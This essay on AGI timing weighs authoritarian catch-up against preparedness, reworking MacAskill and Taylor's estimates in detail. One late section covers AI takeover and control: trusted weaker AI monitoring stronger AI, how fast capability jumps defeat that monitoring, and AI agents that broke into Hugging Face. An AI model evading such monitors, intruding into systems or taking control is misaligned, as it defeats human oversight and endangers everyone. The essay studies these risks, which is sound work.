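| The US has a 90% chance of leading | 10% | 24% |

In the first row, regime change makes little difference because the two possibilities nearly cancel out. In the second, it more than doubles the risk of an authoritarian leader, and most of that risk comes from the United States. The less likely China is to catch up, the more the case for or against delay depends on whether American democracy lasts.

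## How much worse would a future led by authoritarian states be?

If delay gives authoritarian states a larger share of the future, it does harm only to the extent that they would use that share worse than open societies would. We may be able to judge this even so far ahead. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that most people readily judge a civilisation run by AI after a takeover to be worse than one run by humans. He sees no strong reason to have a view on that question but not on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

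### Who decides, and who can object

When more people share power, the group in charge is more likely to include someone with good moral views. Suppose one person in 1,000 has worked out what would make the future best. A random group of 20 people has a 2% chance of including such a person, while a random group of 10,000 almost certainly includes several. Rulers are not a random sample, and people who have spent their lives pursuing power may be less likely than average to have thought hard about this.

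Rulers who punish dissent also miss arguments that might change their minds. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note that persecuted groups won better treatment by persuading, protesting and striking. A government can ban all three. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but allows such campaigns, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. This suggests that China's system of government is a bigger obstacle to similar reforms than its culture.

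Open societies have done less for those who cannot campaign for themselves. Factory farms around the world, including in democracies, slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. If AI systems can have feelings, developers could design them never to complain. People in open societies are free to speak up for animals and AI systems, but voters may not listen.

Dictatorships are also bad at noticing their own mistakes. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Their subordinates had reason to keep quiet, because a warning could sound like disloyalty. But Caplan adds that such regimes can be very effective when a goal mainly requires resources and force. Stalin,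 for example, got nuclear weapons remarkably quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the Soviet economy.

These examples come from totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. Caplan considers China to have been merely authoritarian since the reforms that followed Mao's death in 1976. The crimes of Stalin and Mao therefore show how bad one-party rule can become, but they are a poor guide to what a Chinese lead would probably bring.

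### How past dictatorships ended

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states. Caplan thinks popular anger mattered less than people suppose, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. War ended Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China changed mainly through succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, began moderate reforms that got out of control, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

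This is consistent with the finding that 92% of regimes survived when an autocrat died in office, because a ruler's death can improve a country without bringing democracy. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, but the new leaders were much less brutal.

Caplan thinks successors softened partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut its officials off from the outside world, as North Korea does, but it then falls behind countries that keep learning from one another. If it stays open, its future leaders may lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries for its officials to admire or for it to fall behind.

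Caplan put the chance that such a government would arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000 at 5%. He raised his estimate to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they show how much he thinks depends on some countries remaining outside such a government.

Ordinary authoritarian states face a milder version of the dilemma. Many make their citizens prosperous enough that a trip abroad is not very demoralising, so they can stay open without much danger. Today's Chinese regime is therefore less terrible than Mao's but may be harder to remove.

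### How AGI could make a regime permanent

*Persistent Path-Dependence* explains how AGI could remove each of these limits. Its central argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant government would write down the rules it wanted to preserve, train an AGI to enforce them, and give that AGI authority over automated soldiers and police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original and ask it whether they still followed the rules, as if Americans could consult James Madison whenever they disagreed about the Constitution.

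Death need no longer end the ruler's control if medicine could stop ageing, or if an AI could closely imitate him. With such an AI in the 1950s, Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Revolt would also be unlikely, because most new beings would probably be AI systems, which the government could design to support its rule. MacAskill notes that such a dictatorship would hardly need to watch its citizens, because it would know they would never rebel.

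Outside rivals would disappear if one country came to dominate the world. They might also become harmless if AI made defence much easier than attack. Each country could then keep its territory and political system indefinitely without conquering anyone.

Better advice would prevent many of the blunders that weakened earlier dictators. An AI that was not afraid of Stalin could have warned him of Hitler's plans. But it would also have helped him pursue his other aims, including bad ones that better information would not have corrected.

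A regime would not need all of this technology at the start. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each period after that lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and they will almost certainly fall eventually. If they halve the risk with each period, their chance of never losing power is about 81%.

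Caplan doubted that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world. He thought modern communications would spread the technology before the leading country could exploit its monopoly. The technology is less likely to spread in time if the intelligence explosion is fast and driven by software.

Democracies could use the same methods. MacAskill imagines the United States reaching superintelligence first and AGI then enforcing institutions based on the liberal ideas of the country's founders. If lock-in is possible, who leads when it happens matters much more, because a later generation may be unable to reverse the result. But even a democracy would make its present mistakes permanent if it locked in its present values.

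### Would American leadership be better?

American leadership could also concentrate power, through an AI-enabled coup or a gradual loss of voters' influence. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. It therefore recommends trying to prevent any single country from dominating the world after AGI.

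Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that this sounds liberal but risks becoming illiberal in practice. Someone would presumably have to stop people from acting before the reflection was over. The paper favours adapting existing liberal institutions instead.

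China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since invaded Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq. A dominant China might therefore interfere less in how other countries govern themselves. But for most of that time China had much less power to intervene far from home, so its restraint may partly reflect weakness. It also refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. If China came to govern other peoples, its treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs might be a better guide than its foreign policy.

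Life under a secure Communist Party might also be freer than it is now. Governments repress critics largely because they fear losing power. If automated police made rebellion hopeless, China's leaders could safely ignore insults and small protests. Most people might be healthy, rich and fairly content. But Stalin and Mao were both secure until they died, and neither became less repressive. And if speech cannot change what the government does, being free to complain would not help people correct its mistakes.

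State control of information might even protect people from harmful ideas spread by AI. A government that already filters what its citizens read could quickly block a false but compelling ideology. *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* suggests that digital technology may create order in autocracies and chaos in democracies, though its author thinks it is far too early to tell whether the pattern will last. The persuasion experiments give some support to the worry about harmful ideas, because AI could change people's minds with false claims.

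This protection depends on the censor knowing which ideas are harmful. A government that can block a dangerous ideology can also block criticism of its own, and it can use persuasive AI to spread its views. It might do better than a democracy against an ideology that its leaders recognise as a threat, but it would do worse if they believed the false ideas themselves.

If these replies are right, a Chinese-led future might be comfortable for most people. It could still be far worse than the best future available, because few people would be free to argue for something better.

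### Would a ruler's values improve with reflection?

Advanced AI could help rulers find flaws in their moral views by correcting factual errors, pointing out contradictions and presenting arguments that no human had thought of. If everyone who reflected carefully came to the same conclusions and acted on them, who held power would matter much less. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future in this way.

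Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, partly because the dictator would have to want such advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether the aims are wrong. A dictator could tell an AI to give the same kind of advice.

Great wealth might not make rulers generous either. Someone who owns whole galaxies has more than enough for ordinary comforts, so even a weak wish to do good might lead them to use the rest well. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire for ever more shrines to oneself. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn annually from their wealth.

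Reflection could also drive people further apart. Two people who start walking from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument applies even to people who are willing to reflect. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there is none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

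These doubts apply to voters as well as dictators. MacAskill estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be only 5–10% as good as it could be, so he is not assuming that democracies will get everything right. Democracies may have an advantage because they leave power with people who disagree and can bargain with one another.

### A larger share or sole control?

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a summary of MacAskill and Taylor's note, makes a claim about authoritarian countries controlling more of the future, not all of it. The table uses assumptions invented for illustration to show how the future's value would change if open societies' share of the world's power and resources fell from 80% to 50%. A value of 100 means the future would be as good as if open societies controlled everything.

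| Assumption | Value at 80% | Value at 50% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises in proportion to open societies' share, and the rest is worth nothing | 80 | 50 | three-eighths |
| The same, but authoritarian states' share is worth half as much as open societies' | 90 | 75 | one-sixth |
| Trade gives open societies nearly everything they value | 98 | 95 | 3% |
| One side takes everything, and open societies' chance of winning falls from 95% to 50% | 95 | 50 | 47% |

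The second row shows that the loss depends on how bad authoritarian rule would be. If people under it lived fairly good lives, the loss would be less than half the loss in the first row. If it produced enough suffering to be worse than nothing, the loss would exceed three-eighths.

In the last row, the share matters only because it affects the chance of winning. If 60% of the world's computing power were enough to make victory nearly certain, a fall from 80% to 60% would do almost no harm, but a further fall to 50% would do a great deal.

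A divided world also preserves the outside comparison that Caplan considers so important. If open societies held half the world, officials in the other half could still see a different way of life, and people might be able to escape to it. If AI had already made every regime permanent, the comparison would no longer lead to reform, but escape might still be possible.

### When different values can trade

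Trade works best when the two sides care most about different things. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a majority with common-sense moral views and a smaller group that wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could build its ideal society in the Milky Way while the smaller group used all the other galaxies within reach. Each would get a future close to its ideal, even if one group started with much less power.

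Two sides can also use the same resources for both their aims. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, they could build a society whose members have plenty of both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of people who want to reduce wild animal suffering and people who want to leave nature alone. If they agree on the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets a result worth 60 for certain, compared with an average of 50 if they fight for complete control.

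Such bargains are much harder when both sides always want more of the same thing. People who worship different gods may agree that worship matters most and still have little to offer each other, because no temple would suit both equally well. Whether the United States and China could strike a bargain depends largely on what their leaders want. Both countries could have safety and prosperity for their citizens, which would take a tiny fraction of the resources in space, but only one can be the world's most powerful country.

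The two sides also have to keep their promises. Today a government may refuse a good deal because it expects the other side to cheat. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts impossible to break and find bargains that human negotiators would miss. The two countries would still have to agree on how to inspect each other's AI.

Threats are the main danger in a world with several powers. If one government cares about animals and another doesn't, the second could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless the first gives up territory. If the first refuses, the second may carry out the threat, which would leave the world worse off than if the two had never met. Even rare threats could do great damage if suffering counts for more than happiness. For example, if each unit of resources spent on causing harm cancels the good done by ten others, spending 5% of all resources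 on carrying out threats would cancel the good done by half of them.

Trade also requires that many people have something to trade with. If a small group controls China's half of the world, no one will bargain for most of the values held by more than a billion Chinese people. The same would be true of Americans if a small group controlled their half. Majority rule can also prevent trade, for instance if most voters ban something they only mildly dislike but a minority values highly.

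### What the worry about delay needs

If the future's value rises with open societies' share of it, the case against delay requires only that authoritarian states would use their share less well and that this difference would last. It does not require China to take over the world, return to totalitarianism or treat most people cruelly. If China became democratic a century after AGI, or its rulers came to share power, the harm would be much smaller than if AI had made its authoritarian regime permanent.

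Trade makes a larger authoritarian share less worrying, but it does little to ease the worry about sole control, because a dictator who already owned everything would have no need to bargain. If trade between blocs would work well, the case against delay therefore depends mostly on the chance that an authoritarian state gains sole control, or on the damage from threats.

The worry also depends on what an earlier AGI would bring. Suppose it would give the United States complete control, but with a one-in-four chance that a small group then seized power and made the future worthless. That future would be worth 75 on average on the table's scale. Suppose also that a later AGI would remove that danger but leave authoritarian states with half the world. The later future would be worth 50 under the first row's assumption, which would make delay harmful, and 75 under the second, which would make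 it neutral. With trade, it would be worth 95, so delay would make the future better despite China's larger share.

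## What does the published estimate find, and how much of it is guesswork?

MacAskill and Taylor put their own numbers on this trade-off in an appendix to their Forethought note. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say many of its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Each estimated the value of the future without AI takeover for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and both rated 2035 the best.

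### Four chances multiplied together

The calculation assumes that almost all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, one nearly as good as any humanity could achieve. MacAskill and Taylor think a few kinds of failure over the next century would make such a future very unlikely. They therefore use the chance of avoiding all these failures as a measure of how good the future will be.

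Society must avoid extreme power concentration (control by fewer than about 20 people) and other catastrophes, mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Enough of the people in power must then have "good-enough" values, meaning ones that would lead them to the right moral conclusions if they reflected well. Finally, they must actually reflect well, and groups that still disagree must be able to strike good bargains.

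Each chance assumes that society has avoided AI takeover and all the earlier failures. MacAskill's 16% for good-enough values in 2027, for example, applies only to worlds without a takeover, a tiny ruling group or a catastrophe. The four chances can therefore be multiplied, which makes Taylor's total for 2027 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
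|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
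| Product of the four chances | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

A society that avoided all these failures might still miss a near-best future for some other reason. MacAskill and Taylor had no strong opinion on how the chance of such a society reaching a near-best future depends on the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. The totals are therefore useful for comparing dates but too high as estimates of the future's actual value. If the chance were 50% at every date, all the totals would halve and the ranking would stay the same. If it rose over time, later dates would look better than they do here.

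Counting only near-best futures is a severe standard. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* tentatively predicts a comfortable but limited future under the Chinese Communist Party, and this standard gives that future zero value, the same as extinction.

The two authors disagree much more about how good the future will be than about which date is best. Taylor's totals are about four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is far more optimistic about the values of the people in power. In an interview with Wiblin two weeks after the note appeared, MacAskill said that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after choosing to reflect.

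### Where the figures for power concentration come from

Power concentration is the only factor for which MacAskill and Taylor give enough numbers to let others rebuild their estimates. Taylor starts with the chance that the United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage. She then estimates how likely a tiny group is to take control of whichever country dominates. The total risk is the US chance of dominance times the risk of an American coup, plus China's chance of dominance times the risk of extreme concentration of power there.

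| Taylor's inputs | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup risk if the US dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Concentration risk if China dominates | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Results** | | | |
| Risk from US dominance | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Risk from Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Chance of avoiding both | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.6% |

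In 2027, most of the risk comes from an American coup, but by 2045 about nine-tenths of it comes from China. Between 2027 and 2035, the American risk falls by 13 percentage points and the Chinese risk rises by 10, so the total risk falls only slightly. After that, the American risk is already too low to fall much further, while the Chinese risk rises by another 10 points.

The results match Taylor's published figures for 2027 and 2035, but for 2045 the calculation gives 72.6% and she gives 75%. Her inputs are only approximate, and a concentration risk of 45% under China would produce 75%. They also leave some chance that neither country dominates, 5% in 2027 and 15% at the later dates. To get her results, we have to assume that extreme concentration cannot happen if neither dominates, although two very small ruling groups could still divide the world between them.

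MacAskill gives a 90% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage in 2027, falling to 75% in 2035 and 60% in 2045. He puts the chance that the United States, rather than China, wins the race to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50% for the same years. If only the winner of that race could go on to dominate, China's chance of dominance is 4.5% in 2027, 15% in 2035 and 30% in 2045, much lower than Taylor's estimate at every date.

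Like Taylor, he puts the risk of extreme concentration in China at 50%. He puts the American risk at 10–20% "depending on the year". His published figures imply an American risk of about 21% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 16% in 2045. He gives no reason for the rise after 2035, and Taylor expects a fall. If the American risk stayed at 10%, his chance of avoiding concentration in 2045 would be 82% instead of 80.1%, and his total would be 0.043, which matches the total he published. The 80.1% may be a copying mistake, since it is also his figure for 2027.

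Neither author explains why the risk in China should be 50%. They also leave out a coalition of democracies, although MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition would be safer than any single country. He said that one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to all do so. If allied democracies shared control of the leading AI, the risk of extreme concentration might be lower than either author's figure for the United States.

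### Checking the totals

Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but her published total is 0.14. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the lowest values that would round to her figures multiply to 0.152. Either the total is wrong or one of the four chances is. If she meant 50% for good-enough values instead of 55%, for example, the total would be about 0.14.

If the four chances are right, the future on Taylor's figures is 1.75 times as good if AGI arrives in 2035 as it is if AGI arrives in 2045, not 1.93 times. On MacAskill's figures, the recalculated ratio is 1.62. Arrival in 2035 also makes the future better than arrival in 2027 does, by 31% on Taylor's figures and 56% on MacAskill's. The corrections leave the ranking unchanged, but MacAskill's totals for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal, so they give no real reason to prefer either of those dates.

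MacAskill and Taylor calculated these ratios to help people decide which scenario to prepare for. Suppose preparing for AGI in 2035 would lower the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point if AGI came then. On MacAskill's figures, preparing for 2027 would do more good only if it lowered the risk by more than about 1.6 points, because the future it saved would be less valuable. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is.

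Differences in what people can achieve may well be larger than that. A post from the blog Multiplier takes a decisive period between 2029 and 2036 as its baseline. It assumes that work on AI matters three times as much if the period comes earlier and a third as much if it comes later. A threefold advantage would outweigh the extra value that MacAskill and Taylor find in 2035. However, these weights come from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and the post warns that they may be "totally wrong". They also measure how much difference people can make, not whether a later AGI would itself be good.

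### The guesses that decide the ranking

We can see what drives the ranking by calculating how much each chance changes between dates. The table shows relative changes, so a fall from 55% to 40% appears as −27%.

| | Taylor, 2027 to 2035 | Taylor, 2035 to 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 to 2035 | MacAskill, 2035 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | +5% | −6% | +8% | −7% |
| Other catastrophes | −1% | −1% | −2% | −2% |
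| Values | +14% | −15% | +22% | −30% |
| Reflection and bargaining | +10% | −27% | +21% | −4% |
| Total | +31% | −43% | +56% | −38% |

Most of Taylor's fall after 2035 comes from reflection and bargaining, and most of MacAskill's comes from values. Power concentration, the factor that others can rebuild, contributes little to either fall. If we use the same chances for values, reflection and bargaining at all three dates, 2035 still comes first, but it beats 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's, and it beats 2045 by 8% and 10%.

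MacAskill and Taylor say that extreme power concentration is the main reason an early AGI makes the future worse, and that authoritarian influence is the main reason a late one does. They could still be right about authoritarian influence, because it also affects values and reflection. Similarly, a group of 100 rulers is too large to count as extreme concentration but small enough to make good values less likely. But MacAskill and Taylor don't show how they turned these effects into numbers, so no one can check how much the effects contribute.

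Taylor calls her figures for everything except power concentration "illegible guesses". She lists what she considered but doesn't show how it led to a particular number. She worries that if AGI came soon, people would rush to lock in the wrong values. She thinks power is more likely to be concentrated if AGI comes very early or very late, because an early takeoff would be fast and a late one might leave China dominant. She expects decision-makers' values to be somewhat better at later dates, but adjusts only slightly for this.

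MacAskill gives similar reasons for his figures on values and adds one that many readers may not share. He gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values. Utilitarians judge actions by how much they improve everyone's wellbeing, counting each individual equally. He thinks people sympathetic to this view are most likely to have power in 2035, less likely in 2027 and least likely in 2045, but he doesn't explain this order. Someone who rejects utilitarianism, or who thinks many moral outlooks could lead to a near-best future, would have less reason to accept the 30% fall in his values figure after 2035.

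On the question of how well society would reflect, Taylor expects open societies to be most likely in 2035. She is more worried about 2045, because AI might have had longer to spread ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse. She also adjusts her estimates in favour of early dates. A society that avoids a coup and a catastrophe during a very fast takeoff has passed a harder test than one that had years to respond, so it is probably more competent and more likely to reflect well. MacAskill says he feels "particularly un-confident" about his own figures for reflection. He generally expects better ideas to win in an open society, but he is less sure because censorship could block harmful ones.

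Small changes to these guesses would reverse the ranking. If Taylor raised her probabilities for good values and for reflection and bargaining by four percentage points each in 2027, and lowered both by four points in 2035, 2027 would score higher than 2035, at 0.243 to 0.239. A similar eight-point change would put 2045 ahead of 2035. On MacAskill's figures, a three-point change would be enough to reverse either ranking. Few people could say with confidence that the chance of good values in 2035 is 65% rather than 61%.

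MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge this. Before they did the calculation, they expected later dates to be better because early ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they came to fully appreciate that delay makes Chinese dominance more likely. They now think that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily have made 2027 the best date. They consider the numbers less important than the general point that the value of preventing AI takeover depends on how good the future would otherwise be.

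The two authors' agreement on 2035 adds only a little support, because they used the same model, worked on the note together and shared arguments. Their figures cover only three dates, so the true peak could be several years before or after 2035.

### Changing the assumptions

Some assumptions affect the ranking more than others. The table shows several changes to Taylor's figures, with power concentration recalculated from her inputs wherever a change affects it.

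| Change | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Each country's chance of dominance in 2045 stays at its 2035 level | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| The same, and values and reflection also stay at their 2035 levels | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| China has a 10% chance of dominance in 2035 instead of 30%, and the US has 75% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Chinese dominance never leads to extreme concentration | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
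| Chinese dominance always leads to extreme concentration | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| US coup risk stays at 22% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Every future that isn't near-best is worth 20% of one that is | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

If China gains no further ground after 2035, the total for 2045 rises only to about 0.17, because this change affects power concentration alone. If values and reflection also stop getting worse, the 2045 total is about 0.28, the same as for 2035. The true effect of China gaining no further ground probably lies between these figures, because Chinese influence is only one of Taylor's reasons for expecting worse values and reflection in 2045. She also worries about AI-driven changes in values, which could happen whoever leads.

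China may also gain less ground before 2035 than Taylor assumes, because it will be hard for Chinese factories to catch up in advanced chips. If China's chance of dominance in 2035 were 10%, the total would rise to 0.30, 43% higher than in 2027. Doubts about China's progress therefore strengthen the case for 2035 over 2027. They would also strengthen the case for 2045, but not by much unless they changed Taylor's views on values and reflection.

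Taylor doesn't explain her 50% risk of extreme concentration in China, but her ranking would stay the same if that risk were zero or 100%. Although Chinese dominance is the main worry about delay, most of the difference between 2035 and 2045 comes from her other guesses.

American democracy could also weaken while people wait. Suppose again that the United States has a 17% chance of being an autocracy in 2045, and that an autocratic United States has the same risk of extreme concentration as China. Taylor's total for 2045 would then fall by only about 0.005, because she gives the United States just a 35% chance of dominating. The effect would be larger if American dominance were more likely.

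The test that holds coup risk constant matters for a deliberate slowdown. Taylor expects American coup risk to fall partly because a later takeoff would be slower. A slowdown that ended at automation would not bring that benefit, so coup risk might stay at 22%. Her total for 2035 would then be 0.25, still better than 0.21 for 2027. All of that advantage would come from her guesses about values and reflection, because power concentration would be slightly worse than in 2027. A faster takeoff would probably make those guesses less favorable too.

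The danger of a war or pandemic during the wait has little effect on either author's estimate. MacAskill puts the expected loss from such catastrophes at around 3% of the future's value, half from extinction and half from the harm a disaster could do to the survivors' future. Taylor's figures imply that waiting from 2027 to 2035 adds a risk of only about 0.1% a year. The added risk would have to be about 3.4% a year to cancel the advantage of 2035 over 2027 on its own.

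Taylor's figures on war fall steadily from 97% to 95%, but her reasons for them suggest a less simple pattern. In a very fast takeoff, one country might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals thought of going to war. In a very slow one, countries would have more time to agree on treaties. The danger of war could therefore be greatest in between, which would make 2035 look worse than in her estimate.

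The last row of the table shows that if a future that is good but not near-best were worth 20% of a near-best one, 2035 would be only 14% better than 2027 and 29% better than 2045. The large differences between dates therefore depend partly on counting a comfortable but limited future as worthless. The test is slightly too generous because it also values extinction at 20%.

### Adding the risk of AI takeover

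All these totals apply only if humans avoid AI takeover. To compare the dates overall, we need to multiply each total by the chance of avoiding takeover, treating a future after takeover as worth nothing. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* likewise multiplies the chance that we survive by the value of the future if we do. It counts a takeover that leaves humans alive but the future nearly worthless as a failure to survive.

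MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely if AGI arrives later. By then, governments, companies and charities would have spent more on preventing it, and researchers would know more about computer security and about controlling AI. A slower takeoff would help too, because developers plan to use trusted, weaker AI to control stronger AI that they don't trust. The weaker AI can monitor the stronger one, help train it and protect important computer systems from it. This works best when the stronger AI is only slightly ahead. If capabilities jump in a few weeks, the trusted AI may no longer be able to interpret what it is supposed to check. Deliberately slowing AI development might not prevent such a jump.

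The next table shows how much this could matter, using invented chances of avoiding takeover: 70% in 2027, 80% in 2035 and 85% in 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding AI takeover | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Taylor's total times that chance | 0.147 | 0.220 | 0.133 |
| MacAskill's total times that chance | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

With these chances, 2035 is still the best date on both sets of figures, and it beats 2027 by more than before. The two sets now differ on which date is worst. On MacAskill's figures, 2045 becomes better than 2027 if the chance of avoiding takeover is about 4% higher in relative terms, for instance 73% rather than 70%. On Taylor's figures, the chance would have to be 34% higher, or about 94% rather than 70%.

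It is much harder for 2045 to come out better than 2035. On Taylor's recalculated figures, the chance of avoiding takeover would have to be 1.75 times as high in 2045 as in 2035. Since no chance can exceed 100%, this is impossible if the chance in 2035 is above 57%. On MacAskill's figures, the limit is 62%. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* cites Ord's estimate of a 16% risk of existential catastrophe from all causes this century, which would put the chance of avoiding takeover well above both limits. Without changing the other figures, someone could prefer 2045 only if they put the risk of takeover in 2035 at about 40% or more.

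MacAskill and Taylor think the best argument against their view is that today's AI may be unusually safe. Developers train it on huge amounts of human writing before training it to behave in particular ways, so it first learns a great deal about what people value. An AI trained only to win video games such as StarCraft would have had much less opportunity to learn this. Companies will probably build AGI with today's methods if it comes soon, but if it comes much later, they may have switched to methods that make AI harder to control.

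But understanding human values doesn't guarantee that an AI will act on them. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were built with the current approach. Developers also increasingly train such models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes them somewhat more like the game-playing AI in the comparison. Today's methods could still be safer than whatever replaces them, but they would have to be much safer to make 2027 the best date. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 90% in 2027, it would have to be below 69% in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or below 58% on MacAskill's.

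## When would an extra year be worth most?

MacAskill and Taylor's three dates are eight and ten years apart, and averages over such long periods can hide a few years that matter far more than the rest. To compare single years, we can treat the value of the future as two numbers multiplied together. P is how well prepared society is when AGI arrives. B is how much good comes of that preparation, given which countries and people hold the most advanced AI. Delay raises P, but it lowers B as authoritarian states catch up. If V is the value of the future and a dash marks a yearly change, then:

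V = P × B

V′/V = P′/P + B′/B

Waiting therefore increases the value as long as P grows by a larger percentage each year than B shrinks. The best time to stop waiting is when the two percentages are equal. If preparation improves by 5% a year and catch-up reduces B by 3%, another year multiplies the value by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02. If preparation's improvement slows to 2% a year, another year multiplies the value by about 0.99, so it is better to stop waiting.

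The rule can miss a better moment further ahead. If preparation slowed for two years and then sped up sharply, it might be worth waiting through the slow years to reach the faster ones.

### What the published estimate implies

The totals in MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note show only the net effect of the two changes. On Taylor's figures, each year of delay from 2027 to 2035 makes the future about 3% better, and each year after that makes it about 6% worse, or 5% once her total for 2045 is corrected. MacAskill's figures imply that each year of delay makes the future about 6% better until 2035 and about 5% worse after that.

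If the damage from catch-up were a steady 3% a year, Taylor's figures would mean that preparation improved by about 6% a year until 2035 and then got worse by about 3% a year. That would fit her worry that AI will eventually change people's values for the worse. The other possibility is that catch-up becomes more damaging after 2035.

A smooth curve through each author's three corrected totals peaks in 2035 for Taylor and in late 2036 for MacAskill. On both curves, missing the peak by a year loses only about half a percent of the future's value, while missing it by four years loses 8 or 9%. The first year of delay after 2027 gains much more, about 7% on Taylor's curve and 10% on MacAskill's. Three guesses aren't enough to determine a curve's true shape, but any smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Someone who accepts these figures should care a lot about avoiding AGI in 2027 and very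 little about whether it arrives in 2034 or 2036.

### Dangers of waiting and dangers of launching

State risk is danger that accumulates as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit Earth in the next ten years than in the next one. Transition risk, or step risk, is danger that the world faces once, when it moves from one condition to another. The reference article *state vs step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example. Waiting adds to state risk, but it can lower transition risk if people use the time to make the transition safer.

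The wars and pandemics that MacAskill and Taylor worry could happen during the wait are state risks. Forethought's summary of their note suggests that the danger of war could end if one country gained a decisive advantage, or if several used AI to agree on a stable division of power.

Authoritarian catch-up resembles state risk because it grows the longer we wait. But it does harm only if authoritarian states still hold the larger share when superintelligence arrives. Unlike a pandemic, it could be reversed before then if the United States regained a lost lead or China's government became freer.

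In 2021, Binder built a minimal model in which humanity might die out while waiting to launch a superintelligence, or be destroyed by the one it launches. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch in this model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background hazard. This is the same rule as before, with P as the chance that the launch goes well and B as the chance of surviving until then.

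Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a good launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which far outweighs the added 0.1% risk of extinction. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 29 years, until the launch risk is down to about 1%.

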